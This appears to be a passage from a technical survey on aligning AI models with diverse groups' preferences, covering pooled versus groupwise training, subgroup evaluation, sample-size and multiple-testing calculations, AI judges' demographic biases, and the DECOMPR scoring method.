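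Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, if training and use involve the same questions, a pooled model affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. A group's influence on each question is then its share of the judgements on that question. This result applies to a model that reproduces the pooled choice probabilities, but ordinary policy training often makes the majority's answer more likely than those probabilities.

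Researchers estimated preferences for 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset, using 15 features. Maximising average welfare left some raters worse off than random choice would have, as did pooled training. A welfare floor for each person prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from a few people who would otherwise have been below the floor, and leaving any of them out would have benefited everyone else. Following a randomly chosen rater whose choices were error-free gave average welfare 26% below the maximum, a ratio of maximum to achieved welfare of about 1.35. This loss is substantial but much smaller than the theoretical worst cases.

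The estimates for individual people are noisy. When the researchers split each rater's data in half and calculated the effects from each half, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.39. Even a precise estimate would be a bad reason to exclude someone, because a floor is meant to protect the same people whose inclusion most worsens the outcomes for others.

### One policy or several

Much of this conflict exists only because everyone gets the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user. Each type values its own favourite answer at 1 and the other type's favourite at 0. Any policy that treats both types the same has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite raises the average to 1.

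Training a separate policy for each group is easy if nobody belongs to two groups. With ten overlapping groups, there are up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and most would have very little data. Brodkey and colleagues propose groupwise learning from human feedback, which needs only one component policy per group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to, and each comparison updates the policies for all of the rater's groups. The final policy averages over all rounds of training.

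With enough data, no group prefers any fixed policy within the KL budget to the result, on average over its members. Every group therefore gets the Nash factor relative to the best fixed policy for that group alone, which at κ = 5 guarantees at least 39% of the group's best average utility. The guarantee approaches 100% if the group's members share a favourite answer that the KL budget allows. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but covering a group with 1% of users takes about 20 times as many raters in total as covering one with 20%.

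The main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Brodkey and colleagues gave the learner one simulated comparison per person and evaluated it on six overlapping groups, including all participants, people with children, and people who work from home. They measured each group's distortion on held-out ratings and averaged the worst group's distortion over many runs.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings of text answers |
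|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Groupwise learning with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training (all options equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that served everyone the same mixture raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than the no-training baseline did. The last column uses ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The no-training baseline did badly there partly because two of the six answers were false.

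These results are encouraging but come from small problems, in which the method chose among four or six fixed options and did not train a language model. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. The main setting used error-free choices, for which the theory gives no guarantee, although the advantage was similar at κ = 4 (1.09 compared with 1.27 for coffee).

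A bigger obstacle is that the system has to know which groups each user belongs to when it answers, as well as during training. Account settings, custom instructions and memory of past conversations can provide some of this information, but using them reduces privacy. For new or logged-out users, the system has almost none of it. If the available information is unrelated to people's preferences, Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the Nash factor in the worst case.

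However, the system doesn't need to be certain which group a user belongs to. Suppose it guesses each user's group in the back-pain example and gives A or C accordingly. Both groups do better than under the worst-group policy if the guesses are right more than 64% of the time. To beat the best single policy on average, the guesses must be right about 78% of the time.

An assistant could also show A and C side by side, so that both groups could pick their favourite and the assistant wouldn't need to know anything about them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states that Nash learning's guarantee of winning half its comparisons applies only against models that give one answer, so it wouldn't cover a comparison with this assistant. Users would have more to read, though, and some may not know which answer is better for them.

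Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of information. When objectives vary or may change, training a model towards one fixed weighting of them makes it less useful for other weightings, so it is better to apply preferences after training. But if people find a flexible system hard to use well, building in a sensible default may serve them better. His main results concern predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, so they support this argument only by analogy.

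### When each design makes sense

Pooled training is a reasonable choice when the developer cares mainly about average utility, the raters judge the model's own answers, and no group has much to lose. It is simple, and the reply by Oko and colleagues greatly weakens the theoretical case against it on average utility.

The minimax winner has a clearer advantage when the comparisons involve answers unlike the reference policy's, or when majority preferences form a cycle. It also suits a developer who has no group labels, as long as the same people don't lose every vote.

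Worst-group training suits cases with a few sizeable groups, where serving one of them badly would do real harm and the developer is willing to compare their utilities. Setting a utility floor and changing the reference policy only as much as needed to meet it suits a developer with a decent reference policy and an unreliable reward model.

Separate answers give the best result in the table, but only when an answer affects only the person who asked. They don't help with a summary that a whole team will read, or with a decision about whether to assist someone who may hurt others. They also suit differences of taste better than disagreements about facts. Both groups need to hear that back pain with numbness around the groin is an emergency, even if one would prefer to hear it more bluntly.

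## Testing whether the stakeholders are served

Training raises the reward model's score whether or not the answers improve, so a developer needs new human judgements to find out whether stakeholders are better off. These judgements should cover new prompts and come from people who didn't supply the training data. The reward model has learned the original raters' tastes and misunderstandings, and those raters would probably approve of answers that cater to them.

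Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* how much a result can depend on the data behind it. They calculated a maximal lottery over finished language models from LM Arena votes, then checked it on votes they had held back. Its win rates on the two sets differed by about 6 points. The gap was about 2 points for a mixture of models chosen to protect the language group it served worst. The same people could have votes in both sets, so a test on new people would be stricter.

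### Results by group, against the reference policy

Suppose new users in the back-pain example compare each trained policy's answers with the reference policy's. They choose without error, and two answers of the same type count as half a win each. With β = 0.2, the trained policies have these win rates:

| Policy | All users | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 57% | 61% | 39% |
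| Worst-group training | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| Best average that keeps group 2 at its reference utility | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The pass criterion has to match the objective. A developer who looked only at the first column would release the pooled model without learning that group 2 preferred the old one, and would reject the worst-group model even though it meets its objective.

The policy in the last row raises group 1's utility from 0.73 to 0.77 but wins only half its comparisons. Win rates can miss such a gain, so it helps to collect scores as well.

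Real groups can disagree this much. For the five pairs of models on which LM Arena's language groups disagreed most, Khalaf and colleagues found that two randomly drawn groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time.

### Fixing the pass criteria beforehand

A developer who writes the criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the model meets. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes that this danger is acute for language models, because most criteria are in ordinary language and easy to reword. Its researchers fixed their predictions, prompts, criteria and judging scripts before generating any data. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their protocol before the models they would test existed. A developer can do the same by fixing the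 test before the final training run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, covers whether such a plan was public and how the report will break down the results.

The plan should specify how to count ties, refusals and blank answers. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of harmful omissions in medical answers, shows why. Its registered analysis excluded blank answers, but the researchers counted GPT-5.2's as harmful omissions and disclosed the change. Under the registered analysis, five of six models met one of the criteria and GPT-5.2 narrowly missed it.

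The criterion should also require evidence that the new model is acceptable to every group. A test that only checks whether any group significantly prefers the old model is easy to pass with a small sample. If 60% of a group preferred the old model, a test with 100 comparisons would miss that preference about half the time. A better rule requires the lower end of every group's 95% confidence interval for the new model's win rate to be above some minimum, such as 45%.

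### How many comparisons each group needs

Assume first that every comparison comes from a different person. To estimate one group's win rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a developer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 comparisons,

where 0.25 is the variance of a choice when people are evenly split. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a group prefers the new model 55% of the time and not 50%, the number is

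n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780.

Showing that a win rate is above 45% takes about the same number if the group is in fact evenly split. These figures are per group, so testing two groups takes twice as many.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives n ≈ 2.63/δ² as the number of judgements needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models, where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. A 55% win rate requires about 1,050 judgements. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on LM Arena, 17.6% had win rates within 10 points of even. Lee concludes that a failure to find a difference is often due to too few judgements and not to the models being equal.

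Ties increase the number of judgements needed, because only decisive comparisons count towards these totals. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues declared a tie in 10% of their overall verdicts but in 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. At those rates, getting 780 decisive comparisons takes about 870 judgements for overall verdicts and 2,230 for verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. The participants chose their own topics, and many conversations probably never raised a safety issue, so a developer who wants to test safety should choose prompts that raise safety issues.

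Repeated judgements by the same people raise the numbers again, by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ from the formula for effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1:

| Judgements per person | To estimate within 5 points | To detect 55% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 (385 people) | 780 (780 people) |
| 5 | 539 (108 people) | 1,092 (219 people) |
| 10 | 732 (74 people) | 1,482 (149 people) |
| 20 | 1,117 (56 people) | 2,262 (114 people) |

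However many judgements each person gives, the developer can't manage with fewer than 39 people for the first task or 78 for the second.

Ignoring this dependence can make a weak result look strong. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. In one dataset, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. The smallest tested number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy was 500 when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

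### False alarms across many groups

If a developer tests 22 groups, the number Petrova and colleagues recruited, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²², or 68%. This calculation treats the tests as independent, which they aren't when people belong to several groups. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns of the same problem in clinical trials that measure several outcomes without adjusting for the number of outcomes.

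A common remedy is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which *IatroBench* used across its models. The developer compares the smallest of the 22 p-values with 0.05/22, the next smallest with 0.05/21, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Detecting a 55% win rate at the strictest threshold takes about 1,500 comparisons per group, instead of 780 at the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

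A rule that every group must pass needs no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure blocks the release. But a good model may fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of 22 groups, it has less than a 1% chance of passing in all of them. Raising the chance of passing in all 22 to 80% takes about 1,830 comparisons per group. Few developers will pay for that many, so it makes sense to apply the rule to a few groups named in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

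### Checking each component

A failed test doesn't show which part of the training went wrong. Four cheaper checks can help to locate the fault.

*Reward-model accuracy by group.* The developer collects comparisons from new members of each group and counts how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. In the back-pain example with κ = 5, the pooled reward model predicts 75% of all choices, but 92% of group 1's and only 6% of group 2's. An accuracy far below 50% means that the model has a group's preferences backwards.

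To check the reward against fresh human judgement, the developer saves versions of the policy at increasing KL divergences and has new people judge each one. If the reward keeps rising while the human win rate levels off or falls, the policy is over-optimised, and the developer should go back to an earlier version. Comparing neighbouring versions directly takes fewer comparisons than measuring each version's win rate against the reference policy. Detecting a fall in that win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 comparisons for each version. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the earlier version would beat the later one about 55% of the time, so 780 direct comparisons are enough.

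To measure the variety of answers, the developer samples several answers to each prompt and sorts them by what they advise, since different wordings of the same advice don't add useful variety. Five answers include at least one referral 67% of the time under the reference policy, but only 27% of the time after pooled training. Group 2, which prefers referrals, would then seldom see one even by asking again.

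To check whether the trained model has retained its other abilities, the developer gives it and the original model the same questions on tasks that preference training didn't target, in the languages and dialects that stakeholders use. Comparing the answers question by question makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose both models get about 80% of 1,000 questions right, but the trained model gets 60 wrong that the original got right and 40 right that the original got wrong. That 2-point drop is just statistically significant when the developer counts the changed answers, but well within the noise when the developer compares only the two totals.

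### AI judges as stand-ins for stakeholders

Developers are tempted to have a language model judge in the stakeholders' place because there are so many comparisons to pay for. Evidence from 2026 suggests that these models imitate some groups better than others.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models with groups of people who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. They scored how closely each model's distribution of ratings matched each group's, with 1 as a perfect match. When the models were given no information about the rater, their ratings came closest to those of white and college-educated people. Instruction-tuned models scored on average 0.047 higher for white raters than for Black raters, a gap equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step on a five-point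 scale.

Telling an instruction-tuned model which group to represent often made its ratings match that group's less well. On offensiveness, asking for a Black rater's view lowered the match with Black raters by 0.074, and asking for a Black woman's lowered it by 0.087. The models exaggerated the differences between groups. Black raters' average was 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings hardly differed from men's, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from being told the group. Models without instruction tuning did move towards nearly every group. None of the rated texts were assistants' answers, so the effects may differ in size for those.

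*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar skew in legal judgements about what is reasonable. Models answered more like older, white, male and more educated people, though the differences on individual questions were often small.

Examples of a person's own judgements are more useful than a demographic label for simulating that person. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters compared answers from Anthropic's HH data and then explained their choices aloud. Showing a model up to eight of a rater's past judgements, with the explanations, helped it predict that rater's other choices. The best gain over a model shown no examples was 9.9 points. But raters who often departed from the consensus were harder to simulate, and a test of how a minority is treated most needs to represent such people.

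AI judges look better when they are tested against the majority view. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge matched the majority verdict of 288 participants on argument quality 72% of the time, while any two people agreed only 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to predict than a person. If every question split people in the same proportions, a judge that matched the majority 72% of the time would match a random individual about 58% of the time, hardly more often than another participant would. A fairer test in the same study still favoured the judge. In 84% of cases, it agreed with the rest of the panel at least as well as a left-out person did.

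An AI judge can also have defects when its scores correlate well with human scores. The judge in *EuroExec* (2026) correlated with human scores better than people did with each other, but it overrated the best models, underrated the worst and missed the range of human opinion. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that judges have different biases, such as toward long answers, and that an accuracy figure doesn't show them.

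A developer can still combine AI judgements with a smaller human sample by measuring how the two differ and correcting for it. How much smaller the sample can be depends on how often the AI judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge agrees with members of a group on 70% of pairs, and both choose the new model about half the time. Even with unlimited AI judgements and the best possible weighting, the correction reduces the human comparisons needed by only 16%, from 780 to about 655. At 90% agreement, the developer needs about 280. A judge with 70% agreement is useful for catching obvious failures between human tests, but it can't replace those tests.

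### DECOMPR: scoring people separately from weighting them

When one answer must serve several people, an AI judge that gives a single overall score has to estimate how satisfied each person is and decide how much weight to give them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, argue that these weights shift from one evaluation to the next. Such shifts distort the score most when an answer serves people unequally. For example, moving 0.1 of the weight from one person to another changes the score by 0.06 if their utilities are 0.2 and 0.8, but not at all if both are 0.5.

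The experiment used 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, each rewritten 55 times with its content unchanged. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers could move a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. For medium and good plans, the variance between rewrites was 1.87 times as large with eight travellers as with two. But shifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in one judge's scores, so unstable estimates of satisfaction were the larger problem.

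Their method, DECOMPR, has three steps:

1. Before seeing any plan, fix each person's weight. A parser rates how hard each person is to satisfy, d_i, from their firm requirements, softer wishes and conflicts with others. The weight is proportional to exp(d_i/τ), where a larger τ makes the weights more equal.
2. For each plan, estimate each person's utility u_i in a separate evaluation. Tools and programmed checks settle as much as possible, and a language model judges the rest.
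3. Add up the utilities, each multiplied by its weight.

In one illustration, three travellers have difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 and utilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights give the plan a score of 0.72. With τ = 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the score falls to 0.55 because the traveller who is hardest to please has the largest weight and the lowest utility.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and tested it on 650 planning tasks:

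| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before reinforcement learning) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Fixed rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Only the comparison with the reference policy, in the first row, shows that the three simpler rewards made the plans less fair than they were without reinforcement learning.

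The main comparison has no training run with separate utilities and equal weights, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty weights helped. Equal weights were about as stable as DECOMPR's in the rewriting test. The difficulty weights also give travellers a reason to exaggerate, since those who list more requirements count for more. All the results concern travel planning. Estimating each group's utility separately is useful for evaluation whatever the weights are, because a developer can publish the estimates and let critics apply their own weights.

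### When preferences are the wrong target

All of these tests measure what people prefer, but what people prefer may not be good for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences change with context. A single utility scale can't represent values that a person can't trade off against each other. Pooling comparisons also mixes judgements about one standard, such as whether an answer is harmful, with judgements about which answer is better overall.

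Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that preferences can rest on false information or adapt to poor circumstances. For example, someone who has never been able to afford a doctor may not think to want a referral.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on these standards, which could differ between systems. For the back-pain question, people might agree that an assistant must name the warning signs that need a doctor, must not claim unjustified certainty, and must leave the choice about exercise to the user. Groups 1 and 2 could both accept these standards while disagreeing about A, B and C.

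This is a better target than raw preferences for questions where people care about reasons, but it still has to be tested on people. The first test is whether stakeholders who took no part in the negotiation accept the result. Li cites a study in which historically disadvantaged communities in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from developers' rules, and warns that participation can favour groups with the time and organisation to take part.

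A developer also has to test whether people apply the standard the same way. Men and women gave different toxicity ratings under one written definition, as described earlier. If group 1 thought 90% of the answers met the back-pain standard and group 2 thought only 60% did, the groups would still disagree, but about what the standard requires. The sample sizes above also apply to these pass rates.

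Neither test shows whether the advice helped people. To find out, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to the old or the new model and ask them some weeks later how their backs are and whether they regret following the advice. Random assignment matters because many people's backs get better whatever advice they receive.
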